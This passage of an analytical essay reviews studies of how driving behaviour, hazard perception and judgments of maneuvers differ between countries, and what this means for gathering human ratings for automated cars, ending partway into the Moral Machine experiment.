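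Other projects have tried to remove disagreement. Seven annotators with PhD-level training labeled the data for *WaymoQA* (2025), a set of questions and answers about driving scenes. Scenes went back for new answers if they were ambiguous or if agreement was below 0.7 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The final agreement was above 0.90. This approach is sensible when a question has a right answer, but we can learn little from the final figure about how much the annotators disagreed at the start.

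Song and colleagues avoided disagreement by having one author label all 1,166 of their test pairs. Sun and colleagues later removed 304 of these, about 26 percent, because neither drive was clearly better. They describe a typical case as a choice between creeping forward and staying still when both are safe. They argue that forcing a choice between equally good drives adds noise and may teach a model preferences that do not carry over to new scenes.

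They are right if every rater is indifferent between creeping and waiting. But half of all drivers might firmly prefer creeping and the other half waiting, and we can't tell which is the case from one person's labels.

### How people drive and how they want to be driven

A developer could record how a population drives instead of collecting ratings, if people like to be driven the way they drive. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption on 15 university students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile route. They later returned as passengers and experienced four driving styles on parts of the same route: an aggressive style, a defensive one, another student's and, without being told, their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students would not recognize their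 own driving.

Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, with defensiveness measured from details such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks. The preference for more defensive driving was clear on two tasks, one of which involved changing lanes around a slow car while another car approached quickly, and then merging back into steady traffic. On a different task, the students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own, and several had driven more cautiously than even the defensive car.

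On each task, 80 to 93 percent of the students gave their top rating to the driving style they considered closest to their own. But 46 to 67 percent identified the wrong style as theirs. One student complained that a car had left more room than he or she would have, but the car was replaying that student's own driving.

The study had only 15 students, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The main statistical test also treated each task as a separate observation, although the same students supplied all the answers, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.012 implies. The simulator did not move, and the students could choose among only four styles. Still, it is plausible that people become more cautious when somebody else is driving.

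Labels from Song and colleagues show that a rater can find a real driver too timid as well as too aggressive. In 503 of their pairs, a trained driver had made slow progress and the alternative was a faster computer-generated trajectory. Their annotator preferred the human's driving in only 60.4 percent of these pairs. The researchers had picked out scenes where the driver was slow, so the result doesn't mean that people generally want faster cars.

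Recordings of a population's driving are therefore a poor substitute for its ratings. Making the recorded driving slightly more cautious would not reliably fix this, because the difference between how people drive and how they want a car to drive changes with the situation and may also vary between places. Drivers in one city may squeeze into short gaps because they like to keep moving, while drivers in another do so only because others rarely let them in. Their recordings could look identical, but the second group might much prefer a car that waits.

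## How does driving differ between countries?

Researchers know more about how people in different countries drive than about how they want to be driven. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires and simulators rather than real traffic, as Dong and colleagues noted in their 2024 review. One of the most widely used questionnaires is the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ), which James Reason and his colleagues published in 1990. It lists things drivers shouldn't do and asks people how often they did each one in the past year, from 0 (never) to 5 (nearly all the time).

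The DBQ separates errors from violations. Errors are unintended, such as missing a "Give Way" sign, failing to notice a pedestrian or misjudging the speed of an oncoming car, while violations are deliberate. Ordinary violations, such as speeding, break a rule or a safe practice without hostile intent. Aggressive violations, such as angrily chasing another driver, express hostility. Violations are more likely than errors to reflect local custom because drivers choose to commit them.

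### Six countries compared

*Cross-cultural differences in driving behaviours* (Özkan, Lajunen and colleagues, 2006) compared 242 drivers from each of six countries, Finland, Great Britain, Greece, Iran, the Netherlands and Turkey. The samples were matched by age and sex, each with 146 men and 96 women and an average age of about 30. The drivers answered eight questions about errors, eight about ordinary violations and three about aggressive violations.

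The countries had very different safety records. In 2001, traffic crashes killed 7.5 people per billion vehicle-kilometres in Great Britain, 8.9 in the Netherlands and 9.1 in Finland, but 26.7 in Greece and 73 in Turkey. The researchers therefore expected drivers from Greece, Turkey and Iran to score higher on all three scales.

| Country | Errors | Ordinary violations | Aggressive violations |
|---|---|---|---|
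| Finland | 0.53 | 1.21 | 0.78 |
| Great Britain | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| Netherlands | 0.56 | 1.19 | 0.67 |
| Greece | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| Turkey | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| Iran | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

These averages, which are adjusted for age, sex and annual mileage, confirm the prediction for aggressive violations. They only partly confirm it for errors, because Iranian and Turkish drivers scored higher than Finnish, British and Dutch drivers, but Greek drivers did not clearly differ from those three groups. Contrary to the prediction, the same three groups reported more ordinary violations than Greek and Turkish drivers. Iranian drivers scored the same as Finnish drivers, so drivers in safer countries did not consistently report more ordinary violations.

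Speeding explains much of this result. Drivers in the three northern countries scored between 2.16 and 2.41 for speeding on a motorway, compared with about 1.3 in the other three. Without the two questions about speeding, the gap in ordinary violations between Finland and Turkey almost disappears. The averages become 1.04 in Iran, between 0.83 and 0.92 in the northern countries, 0.80 in Turkey and 0.76 in Greece.

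Northern drivers may really speed more. Dong and colleagues cite a survey of 32 countries that also found more speeding in Europe and North America than in Africa, Asia and Oceania. But Özkan and colleagues point out that strict enforcement may also make drivers more aware of their speeding. On many Turkish roads, traffic moves much faster than the limit, and a driver who keeps up with it may not consider this a violation worth reporting.

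Two of the questions resemble the example of the car on the ramp. British drivers were the most likely to report pulling out of a junction so far that a driver with priority had to stop. They averaged 0.99, compared with 0.79 in Iran and 0.34 in Finland. Iranian drivers were the most likely to report staying in a closing motorway lane until the last minute and then forcing their way into the next one. They averaged 1.15, compared with 0.47 to 0.73 elsewhere. A ranking of countries by how pushy their drivers are would therefore depend on which behaviour it used.

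### Driving style and crashes

Özkan and colleagues also tested whether driving style mediates the link between country and crashes, meaning that country influences how people drive, which in turn influences how often they crash. If so, the difference in crashes between countries should shrink once the analysis controls for driving style.

Allowing for driving behaviour reduced the differences in crashes between countries, but often not by much. Iranian drivers reported 1.88 more crashes over three years than the average for the other five countries. Allowing for aggressive violations reduced the difference to 1.80, and allowing for errors reduced it to 1.72. The effect was larger in Greece, where allowing for aggressive violations reduced the difference from 0.52 to 0.30. Ordinary violations explained very little. Driving behaviour therefore only partly mediates the differences between countries,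 and most of Iran's extra crashes must have other causes.

These figures are based on the raw differences between the samples, so they do not adjust for how far people drove. The Greek drivers reported about eight times the annual mileage of the British drivers, which would give them many more opportunities to crash.

The study also relied entirely on what drivers said about themselves. People may follow informal rules on the road but answer questionnaires according to the formal ones. *Cross-cultural differences in driver aggression, aberrant, and positive driver behaviors* (2020), a survey of 743 drivers in five countries, found that drivers in Estonia, Greece, Kosovo and Turkey, but not Russia, described other drivers as more aggressive than themselves. They may have been overlooking some of their own aggression when they answered.

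### Does the questionnaire measure the same thing everywhere?

Comparing scores also requires measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in every group. According to Özkan and colleagues, for example, honking clearly expresses aggression in Scandinavia, while drivers in Southern Europe and Iran use the horn for many messages, including thanks. The DBQ asks only about honking out of annoyance, which should exclude friendly beeps. But even an annoyed beep may be much less serious where honking is common.

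The researchers checked for this using factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. It gives each question a loading, a number for how strongly it belongs to its group. They then compared the loadings in each country with those in Great Britain, using a coefficient called Tucker's phi:

φ = Σ(x_i × y_i) / √(Σx_i² × Σy_i²)

Here x_i is the loading of question i in Great Britain and y_i is its loading in the other country. If one set of loadings is a fixed positive multiple of the other, φ is 1. The researchers treated values above 0.95 as a sign of similarity, and values below 0.90, or 0.85 on a more lenient standard, as a sign of a real mismatch.

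The ordinary violations scale matched the British version well, with values from 0.92 to 0.95. The errors scale was less consistent, at 0.83 to 0.91. The aggressive violations scale did not match, with values of 0.89 in Iran, 0.83 in Turkey, 0.74 in the Netherlands, 0.70 in Finland and 0.60 in Greece. Greek drivers had by far the highest score for aggressive violations, but the scale also matched the British version least in Greece.

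The difference between Greek and Finnish drivers depended on the type of aggression. Greek drivers averaged 2.39 for honking in annoyance, compared with 1.00 in Finland. For chasing another driver in anger, the Greek average was 0.56 and the Finnish average was 0.71, which is not a statistically significant difference. The total score therefore does not show that Greek drivers are more aggressive in every way.

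Even when a scale matches well between countries, some of its questions can relate to the rest of the scale differently. Forcing your way out of a junction had a loading of 0.69 in Turkey and 0.61 in Great Britain, but only 0.19 in Finland. People who did this also tended to commit other ordinary violations in Turkey and Great Britain, but the connection was weak in Finland.

Similar loadings are also not enough to make averages comparable. Two thermometers can rise and fall together while one always reads three degrees too high. Comparing averages requires evidence that people who drive the same way would give the same answers in both countries, and Özkan and colleagues did not test this. The Turkish driver who keeps up with fast traffic and doesn't count it as speeding would break this condition. The finding about ordinary violations is therefore less certain than the high values of φ make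 it seem.

### Horns, lanes and merging

Reports of what drivers do on the road avoid some of these problems, but good comparisons between countries are rare. Dong and colleagues describe honking as very common in India, Thailand, Vietnam, Italy and Greece, common in China and Egypt, and uncommon in Canada and the United States outside big cities such as New York. It is very uncommon in Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, where the law allows it only as a warning. Much of this information again comes from blogs.

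Their account of lane discipline has even less support. They describe drivers in the United States and Australia as keeping their distance and respecting lane markings, and drivers in Italy and Greece as changing lanes more often and driving closer together, but they cite no measurements. The six-country study's results for Greece suggest otherwise. Greek drivers averaged 0.85 for following so closely that they would struggle to stop in an emergency, while Finnish drivers averaged 1.40. The two accounts could both be right, because drivers answering the question decide for themselves how close is too close, and that threshold may differ between countries.

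A review by Dong and colleagues includes a 2024 comparison of merging in Germany and the United Kingdom. British drivers mainly expected a car on the slip road to accelerate, while drivers in Germany clearly preferred slowing down. Dong and colleagues also write that Chinese drivers on a main road commonly slow to let others merge even when they have priority, and that North American drivers seldom do, but they cite no source for this contrast. If it is accurate, a car that pushes in could get more help in China than in North America, at least from other cars.

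### The same street in two countries

Roads and drivers both differ between countries, but virtual reality can show people from different countries the same road. The two most useful experiments of this kind studied pedestrians, so they can only suggest what drivers would do.

*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) analyzed an experiment with 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo. Everyone crossed the same virtual two-lane street 60 times, with cars passing at 30 km/h and gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. When people crossed alone and without a zebra crossing, the median gap they accepted was 6.5 seconds in both countries, but the Japanese participants accepted fewer short gaps. The middle half of the accepted gaps ran from 5.5 to 7.5 seconds in Japan and from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds in Germany. The Japanese participants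 also waited longer, with a median of 12.7 seconds compared with 9.5 in Germany.

The groups differed more in how they reacted to other people. In some trials, virtual pedestrians stepped out into a risky gap of four seconds. The median accepted gap then fell to 5.5 seconds in Germany but stayed at 6.5 in Japan. The lower end of the Japanese range did fall by a second, so some participants there followed the group. Still, much of the difference between the countries did not appear when people crossed alone.

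In *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller experiment with 15 people in Alcalá de Henares, Spain, and 15 in Sydney, Australia. Each participant stood at a virtual crosswalk while an automated car approached. The car braked gently, braked hard or failed to stop in time. Virtual pedestrians nearby waited for the car to stop, stepped out while it was braking, or stepped out before it began to brake. The three car behaviours and three pedestrian behaviours gave nine combinations.

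The researchers measured how far away the car was when the participant entered its lane. A large distance meant that the participant had stepped out before it was clear whether the car would yield. The Spanish participants entered earlier than the Australians in six of the nine combinations, at the 90 percent confidence level. When the car failed to stop, daring companions led the Spanish participants to step out sooner but had no such effect on the Australians. The researchers concluded that the Spanish participants were willing to take more risks.

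This is weak evidence about Spain and Australia. All nine comparisons use data from the same 30 people, a very small sample. The Spanish and Australian groups wore different headset models, which could have affected how far away the car seemed. Also, 60 percent of the Sydney participants were of Asian origin, and the researchers connect their result with earlier findings that Asian pedestrians are more cautious than European ones. If that explains the result, the experiment is not much evidence about Australian driving culture.

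### Differences within a country

Most of the variation in the six-country study was between drivers in the same country, though some of it surely came from faulty memories and careless answers. After adjustment for age, sex and mileage, country accounted for 12.4 percent of the remaining variation in aggressive violations, 10.9 percent in errors and only 3.8 percent in ordinary violations.

Drivers' scores overlap considerably between countries. In a rough calculation from the published averages, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Greek driver would have a higher aggressive violations score than a randomly chosen Dutch driver about three times in four, the widest gap between any two of the countries. By the same calculation, a Finnish driver would score higher than a Turkish driver on ordinary violations about 60 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

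Places within a country can differ even more than these averages do. Li, Klavins and colleagues filmed 3,314 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at 18 intersections in Minnesota for *Identifying built environment factors influencing driver yielding behavior at unsignalized intersections* (2023). Drivers yielded in 40 percent of encounters, but the rate ranged from zero at two quiet sites to 70 percent at the busiest.

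Two of the intersections each had a two-lane main road, a limit of 30 miles per hour and between 10,000 and 13,000 vehicles a day. Drivers yielded in 2.9 percent of 341 encounters at one, which had no marked crosswalk, and in 70.4 percent of 840 at the other, which had one. The sites may have differed in other ways too, but a researcher who filmed one intersection in each of two countries could easily mistake a gap like this for a cultural difference.

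### What can pass for culture

Like road design, traffic speed and the mix of vehicles can create differences that look cultural. In the Minnesota videos, the odds that a driver would yield fell by about 21 percent for every additional mile per hour of speed, so congestion that slows traffic could make drivers look more considerate. Buses and trucks also yielded more often than sedans and SUVs. A city with many buses could therefore have a higher yielding rate than one with few, even if its car drivers were no more polite.

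Dense traffic may also make people look bolder. In the experiment that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, German participants accepted an average gap of 6.2 seconds after letting two gaps pass, but 5.5 seconds after letting five pass. Drivers on a crowded ramp may similarly accept smaller gaps than they would on an empty one. Differences between highway recordings from Germany, China and the United States are also hard to attribute to driving habits, because traffic conditions differ too.

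Enforcement can change driving behavior quickly. *Why drivers refuse to yield* (Yin, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of zebra crossings in Xi'an, China, where the share of drivers who yielded rose from 3.6 to 68.6 percent in 2017, during a national campaign of policing, publicity, better crossings and cameras. A year after the campaign ended, the share had fallen to 34.1 percent. The improved crossings presumably remained, so policing probably accounted for much of the increase. A developer who recorded driving in Xi'an before, during and after the campaign would have seen what looked like three very different driving cultures in the same city.

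*Role of Culture, Income Level and Governance Quality on Driver Behaviours* (Arslan and Özkan, 2024) compared drivers' self-reported violations across 58 countries. Governance quality, measured with World Bank indicators such as the rule of law and control of corruption, accounted for about 58 percent of the variation between countries in violations other than speeding, but did not predict speeding.

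Violations other than speeding correlated as strongly with embeddedness, a measure of how much a society values social ties and group identity, as with governance (0.76 and −0.76). Embeddedness and governance were also closely correlated with each other (−0.73), and governance was closely tied to national income. With so much overlap, a comparison of national averages can't show which of institutions, culture and income affects driving.

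Some researchers avoid this problem by defining traffic culture more broadly, so that it includes vehicles and infrastructure. *The regional differences between countries in traffic safety* (Özkan, 2006) discusses this definition. It may be reasonable for predicting crashes, but it makes deciding what an automated car should copy harder. If drivers merge hastily because their ramps are short, for example, that is not a reason for the car to merge hastily on a long ramp.

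Beliefs about fairness also seem to affect driving, alongside roads and enforcement. Yin and colleagues surveyed 400 drivers in Wuhan about why they might not yield to pedestrians. Of the drivers' justifications, blaming pedestrians, for example for crossing rudely or illegally, was most strongly linked to a lower intention to yield. Justifications were more strongly linked to drivers' intentions than the prospect of penalties or shame was. The survey measured intentions rather than driving, but it suggests that drivers who face the same cameras and fines may still disagree about whether a pedestrian deserves to go first.

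## Do people from different driving cultures judge the same scene differently?

Researchers can control for roads, traffic and policing by showing the same scene to drivers from several countries. Most such experiments use a hazard perception test, in which people watch films shot from the driver's seat and press a button when they see a hazard developing. Britain added a test of this kind to its licensing procedure in 2002. Learners earn up to five points for each of 15 hazards, with more for faster responses, and need 44 out of 75 to pass, according to *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* by Ventsislavova, Crundall and colleagues.

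Deciding whether a merge was a near miss takes a judgment similar to spotting a hazard, though rating someone's driving is a different task. These hazard tests can show whether that judgment depends on where the rater learned to drive.

### Malaysian and British drivers

*Cross-cultural effects on drivers' hazard perception* (Lim, Sheppard and Crundall, 2013) compared the responses of 53 Malaysian and 45 British drivers, most of them around 20 years old. About half had held a license for an average of less than a year, and the rest for an average of about four years. Both countries drive on the left and have similar road rules, but Malaysia's roads are much more dangerous, with 24 deaths per 100,000 people in 2010, compared with 3 in the UK.

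Each driver watched 40 clips, 20 from each country. Half of the clips formed matched pairs that showed the same event in both countries, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked bus. The others showed hazards more typical of each country, such as a Malaysian motorcyclist pulling out from behind a truck into the path of the camera car. The drivers had to click as soon as they saw a situation where they might need to change speed or direction to avoid a collision. After each clip, they described the last hazard they responded to.

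The researchers counted a click if it fell within a window of about five seconds. The window opened when the hazard was clearly on course to obstruct the car and closed when braking or swerving could no longer prevent a collision. The University of Nottingham (2014), where the researchers worked, reports that British drivers took 1.68 seconds on average to respond and Malaysian drivers 2.25 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about eight metres in the extra 0.57 seconds.

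Malaysian drivers also missed more of the hazards. The average response times include only hazards that a driver clicked on in time, so they probably understate the difference between the two groups.

### Seeing a hazard and calling it one

Lim and colleagues used eye-tracking recordings to check whether the Malaysian drivers noticed the hazards later, or noticed them just as early but waited for more danger before clicking. Among the 68 drivers with usable recordings, the two nationalities did not differ significantly in how soon they first looked at a hazard. Across both nationalities, drivers had looked at 96.5 percent of the hazards they failed to report.

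A difference in hazard thresholds would explain this pattern. Suppose everyone watching a clip sees the danger rise from zero by two points per second (the numbers are invented). A driver who clicks at 3.4 points will respond after 1.7 seconds, and a driver who clicks at 4.5 points will respond after 2.25 seconds. If the danger in another clip never gets above four points, the first driver will click and the second won't, although both see the same amount of danger.

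Clicks on other events also support this explanation. For every chosen hazard they caught, British drivers clicked more often than Malaysian drivers on events the researchers had not chosen, especially in the typical Malaysian clips. A higher threshold would make Malaysian drivers click later and on fewer minor events. Slow perception would also delay their clicks, but it would not obviously reduce how many minor events they clicked on.

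The eye tracking doesn't completely settle the matter, because people can look straight at something without taking it in. Lim and colleagues could not rule this out, but they thought it unlikely because the hazards were the most noticeable events in the clips and the drivers had nothing else to do. They also suggest that the two groups may differ in what kinds of event they count as hazards, which would be a difference in categories rather than thresholds.

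The British drivers also had more practice, because they had all passed the official test, which rewards early clicks. Malaysia has no such test, so some of the difference may come from a habit of clicking early rather than a different view of danger. Language may also have contributed, since the researchers simplified their definition of a hazard for people with weaker English.

Lim and colleagues think Malaysian drivers have become desensitized to hazards because they meet so many. If driving itself had this effect, Malaysians with four years of experience should have responded more slowly than novices, unless their greater skill offset the effect. But the researchers found no significant effect of experience on response times in either country. Malaysians may get used to danger before they start driving, as passengers and pedestrians, or desensitization may be the wrong explanation.

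The drivers also rated how dangerous each hazard was, from 1 to 5. In a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, Lim (2017) reports that the two nationalities gave similar ratings overall to the hazards they had correctly identified. She concludes that once an event passes Malaysian drivers' threshold, they view it much as British drivers do.

Malaysian drivers' ratings were no higher than British drivers' ratings, but they leave out every hazard that a driver failed to identify. Malaysian drivers missed more hazards, presumably the milder ones, so the hazards they did rate should have been more dangerous on average and received higher ratings. Since they didn't, Malaysian drivers may have rated the same events slightly lower than British drivers did. Developers who collect marks instead of yes-or-no answers may therefore still find a difference between driving cultures.

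### Predicting what happens next

*A predictive hazard perception paradigm differentiates driving experience cross-culturally* (2014) describes a later test by the same researchers in which thresholds could not affect the score. They cut off the same 40 clips just before the hazard appeared and asked drivers to choose what happened next from four options. A driver can correctly predict that a pedestrian will step out without thinking it very dangerous. Eight volunteers who read the options without watching the clips scored no better than chance, so the wording did not give the answers away.

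The 40 British drivers were more accurate than the 37 Malaysian drivers, so a higher threshold can't fully explain the earlier results. Lim and colleagues concluded that the difference in response times probably came from a combination of skill, thresholds and ideas about what counts as a hazard. British drivers' practice with the official test may have helped them here too.

Skill was probably the smaller part of the difference between nationalities. Excluding variation explained by other factors, nationality accounted for 36.5 percent of the variation in response times in the first test but only 9.4 percent of the variation in accuracy in the second. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different people and measured different things.

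These experiments don't support the belief that chaotic traffic produces sharper drivers. Lim reports that Malaysian drivers predicted hazards less accurately than British drivers in every experiment in the thesis that compared the two groups. Lee, Miller and colleagues (2020) asked Malaysian and British drivers to detect when the vehicle ahead was slowing down while also watching for hazards in side roads. They too concluded that frequent exposure to hazards in Malaysia had not made drivers better at the task.

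### China, Spain and the United Kingdom

Ventsislavova and colleagues gave both kinds of test to more than 300 drivers from three countries. They filmed ten clips in each country and added mirror views so that drivers could see vehicles approaching from behind. They also had the instructions translated into Chinese and Spanish and then back into English to check that the meaning hadn't changed, which makes language a less likely explanation for their results.

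In the first experiment, 148 drivers clicked when they saw a hazard. British drivers reported more hazards than Chinese drivers, even after the researchers excluded four people, all British, for clicking more than 60 times in a block of ten clips. In the second experiment, a new group of drivers predicted what would happen next, and the three nationalities did equally well. The researchers concluded that the threshold for reporting a hazard depends on culture, while the ability to predict hazards does not.

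This result is cleaner than the one from Malaysia because a difference in skill can't explain why British drivers reported more hazards. Practice with the official test is also a less convincing explanation here, though it could teach people to click early without improving their predictions.

However, the groups differed in more than nationality. Among the experienced drivers in the first experiment, 21 of the 23 British drivers were women, compared with 2 of the 19 Chinese drivers. The experienced Spanish drivers drove about 22,000 miles a year on average, and the experienced Chinese drivers about 4,300. If women click sooner than men, for example, some of the difference between the British and Chinese groups would be due to gender rather than driving culture.

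One of the Chinese clips shows something close to a forced merge. A car behind the camera car tries to overtake by entering a slip road, but the slip road ends and the car has to pull back in immediately in front of the camera car. We can't tell from the overall result whether British drivers found this more hazardous than Chinese drivers did, because that result combines the clip with very different events, such as pedestrians walking out from between parked cars.

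### Is it safe to pull out?

*Cross-cultural effects on the perception and appraisal of approaching motorcycles at junctions* (Lee, Sheppard and Crundall, 2015) comes closer to testing how people judge a maneuver. Participants saw photographs from Malaysia and the UK, taken from the viewpoint of a driver at a T-junction who wants to turn right across oncoming traffic. The researchers edited a car or a motorcycle into most of them at a near, intermediate or far distance.

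The first test was whether drivers could see the approaching vehicle when the photograph appeared for only a quarter of a second. The 17 Malaysian and 16 British drivers were equally good at this overall. Both groups found distant motorcycles harder to spot than distant cars, but the difference was smaller for Malaysian drivers, who meet many more motorcycles.

The researchers then showed each photograph for up to five seconds to another 18 Malaysian and 17 British drivers and asked whether it was safe to pull out. Malaysian drivers answered yes 33.2 percent of the time and British drivers 24.5 percent. The table averages the published results over both types of vehicle and both countries' roads.

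| Distance of the approaching vehicle | British drivers who judged it safe | Malaysian drivers who judged it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Intermediate | 6.3% | 20.1% |
| Far | 66.5% | 75.6% |

At the intermediate distance, Malaysian drivers were about three times as likely to judge it safe. This may partly be chance, because the researchers did not find that the difference between nationalities changed significantly with distance. The overall difference was only just statistically significant, and the samples were small.

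Most drivers in both groups still answered no for near and intermediate vehicles and yes for far ones. A developer who kept only the majority answer for each distance would get identical labels from Malaysia and the UK.

Individual drivers from different countries also disagreed little more often than drivers from the same country. If all photographs at the same distance are treated as interchangeable, the percentages in the table imply that two randomly chosen British drivers would give different answers about 19 percent of the time, two Malaysian drivers about 26 percent, and one driver from each country about 23 percent. A developer who looked only at how often pairs of raters disagreed could easily miss the difference between the countries, which shows up in the averages.

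Lee and colleagues suggest that Malaysian drivers may take more risks, or at least leave smaller margins for error. But drivers had to guess speed from still photographs, and Malaysian drivers may have assumed that the approaching vehicle was slower and so thought they had more time. The researchers doubt this, partly because the usual speed limit on these roads is higher in Malaysia (60 km/h) than in the UK (30 mph, or about 48 km/h). However, they don't know how fast people actually drive there.

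They also suggest that Malaysian drivers may be more likely to expect an approaching driver to slow down or give way. This possibility matters most for automated cars. If drivers in Malaysia usually make room, pulling out into a shorter gap may be reasonable there but dangerous in the UK. The two groups would then judge safety differently because each correctly expects how drivers in its own country will behave.

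The researchers asked only about safety, not courtesy. The photographs also covered only one maneuver, so nobody had to choose between pulling out and waiting a particular length of time.

### Lima and New York

A more recent comparison found little difference between drivers from Lima and New York. For *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) showed ten student drivers from each city 20 five-second dashcam clips, ten from Lima and ten from New York. Each clip came with 20 questions. Five of these asked participants to rate, from 1 to 10, how cluttered and hazardous the scene was, how likely they were to encounter something similar, and how well they and an automated vehicle would each handle it.

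The researchers measured the distance between each pair of people by adding up the differences between their ratings. On a map based on these distances, the drivers from Lima and New York formed a single cluster, whichever city the clips came from. AI models that answered the same questions were further away. The drivers' written answers to other questions were also similar. The researchers concluded that drivers from the two cities answered similarly, and that the cities may be "chaotic in similar ways".

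With only ten people from each city, a moderate difference would be easy to miss. The researchers report a formal test that found no significant effect of geography on the written answers, but it compared clips filmed in Lima with clips filmed in New York, not the two groups of drivers. The test also left out the numerical ratings.

The participants were also all students aged 18 to 30 who were fluent in English, which makes the Lima group unlike most drivers in Lima. The New York group may not represent New York's driving culture very well either. Cespedes and colleagues needed about six months to find ten people because most students in the city don't drive, and some of those they found were exchange students. If several had learned to drive elsewhere, the study compared Lima with a mixture of places.

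The choice of clips may also matter. The researchers started with 200 clips and picked the ones on which ten AI models disagreed most, but these are not necessarily the scenes that drivers from different countries would judge differently. For example, every model may find it easy to describe a car squeezing into a gap, while people disagree about whether it should have done so.

Nobody in the study had to judge whether the driver in a clip had driven well or choose between two maneuvers, so the results don't show that drivers in Lima and New York would rank merges the same way.

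These findings are compatible with those from Malaysia and China. If people's thresholds depend on how dangerous their home roads are, drivers from two cities with difficult traffic might judge scenes similarly, while Malaysian and British drivers would not. The type of question could also matter. Malaysian and British drivers differed when they had to decide whether something was a hazard, but not overall when they rated the hazards they had identified. The drivers from Lima and New York gave ratings from the start. To separate these explanations, a study would have to ask the same drivers both kinds of question about the same clips.

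### Ratings of automated driving

Few studies compare what people in several countries want from an automated car. Tolbert and Nojoumian (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars*, surveyed 52 people in the United States, 64 in Germany and 41 in Panama. They asked 57 questions about how participants drove and how they expected a self-driving car to behave, and found clear differences in expectations between the groups.

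As with the questionnaires about people's own driving, two people may give the same answer but mean different things by it, so the survey doesn't show which merges they would choose.

*Cross-cultural differences in the acceptance of decisions of automated vehicles* describes an online experiment whose ratings are much closer to those developers collect. Participants in China, Germany, Japan and the United States judged how acceptable an automated vehicle's decisions were in four overtaking scenarios. Most earlier research on acceptance focused on driving dynamics, such as how hard a car accelerates or brakes. The researchers instead studied what the car decided to do, which is also the main difference between pushing in at the end of a ramp and waiting there.

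Four overtaking scenarios are a small sample of driving, though, and people's views on overtaking may not carry over to merging. Drivers usually overtake to save time, whereas a driver at the end of a ramp has to get into the main lane, so someone could reasonably be strict about overtaking and lenient about merging. Dong and colleagues review a comparison of ramp merging in Germany and the UK, but it covers only those two countries and focuses on what drivers expect from each other.

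None of these studies had large groups of drivers from several countries rank the same alternative maneuvers. A developer who wants to know whether Malaysian and British raters would choose different merges has to infer it from experiments on hazards and junctions.

### What this implies for the merge

Everything that follows about the ramp is inference. Malaysian and British raters would probably both notice the car behind and see that the gap was short. They would probably also agree about extreme cases, such as a merge that causes a collision or one into a very long gap. Malaysian raters would be somewhat less likely than British raters to call a borderline merge a near miss, and the same may be true of Chinese raters.

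The junction experiment gives a rough idea of how much this could affect ratings. British drivers judged it unsafe to pull out in front of a vehicle at the intermediate distance about 94 percent of the time, and Malaysian drivers about 80 percent of the time. Under Waymo's rubric, a trajectory loses two of its ten points for a near miss. If raters from each country classed pushing in as a near miss at those same rates and found no other faults, it would average 8.1 points from the British raters and 8.4 from the Malaysian raters.

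A difference in thresholds of this size would reverse the ranking only when the two options were already close. If both groups gave waiting an average of 9, both would prefer it. If both gave it 8.25, the British raters would prefer waiting and the Malaysian raters would prefer pushing in. This is a much smaller effect than in the earlier hypothetical case, where every member of one group gave pushing in 10 points and every member of the other gave it 6.

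The calculation assumes that people judge a moving merge as they judge a photograph of a junction, and that they judge an automated car as they would judge whether to pull out themselves. The second assumption is especially doubtful, because the students in Basu and colleagues' simulator generally wanted a car to drive more defensively than they drove themselves. If people in both countries were more cautious when rating than when driving, the difference between them could shrink, or it could persist at longer gaps.

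The score for waiting is even harder to predict. Raters with a high hazard threshold might see little reason to wait and deduct points for hesitation, which would widen the difference between the groups. But none of the hazard experiments measured whether participants thought a driver was too cautious, or whether they thought the driver behind should make room. Two groups with identical thresholds could still disagree about making room.

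## What does the Moral Machine show about disagreement between countries?

The Moral Machine, the best-known international comparison of opinions about automated cars, is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid a fatal crash. None of its scenarios involves merging. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities put it online in June 2016, and Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). By then, people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. Other researchers have since used the data to design a voting system for such dilemmas and to test language models, as in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025).

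The countries disagreed, but whether they would also disagree about a car at the end of a ramp depends on the kind of disagreement and on how much of it came from the design of the website's questions.

### Thirteen dilemmas per session

Each dilemma offered two outcomes. In one, a group of one to five characters died and another group survived, and in the other the reverse happened. In one example, a car with failed brakes can either stay on course and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred and had no third option.

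A session consisted of 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 covered six factors, with two dilemmas for each: the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and number. In every dilemma, the website also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

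These nine factors allowed about 26 million different dilemmas, so two users almost never saw the same one, and the Moral Machine researchers could only compare averages over many dilemmas. In the Reasonable Crowd, about 24 people judged each pair of videos, so Helou and colleagues could count how many disagreed about each pair.

### The average marginal component effect

The average they used is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in a character's chance of being spared when one attribute changes and everything else varies at random. For age, it is

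AMCE = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

Worldwide, the probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the older one. In a dilemma about age, the car spares one group or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If p is the probability that the younger group is spared, then p − (1 − p) = 0.49 and p = 0.745, which means users spared the younger group about three times in four.

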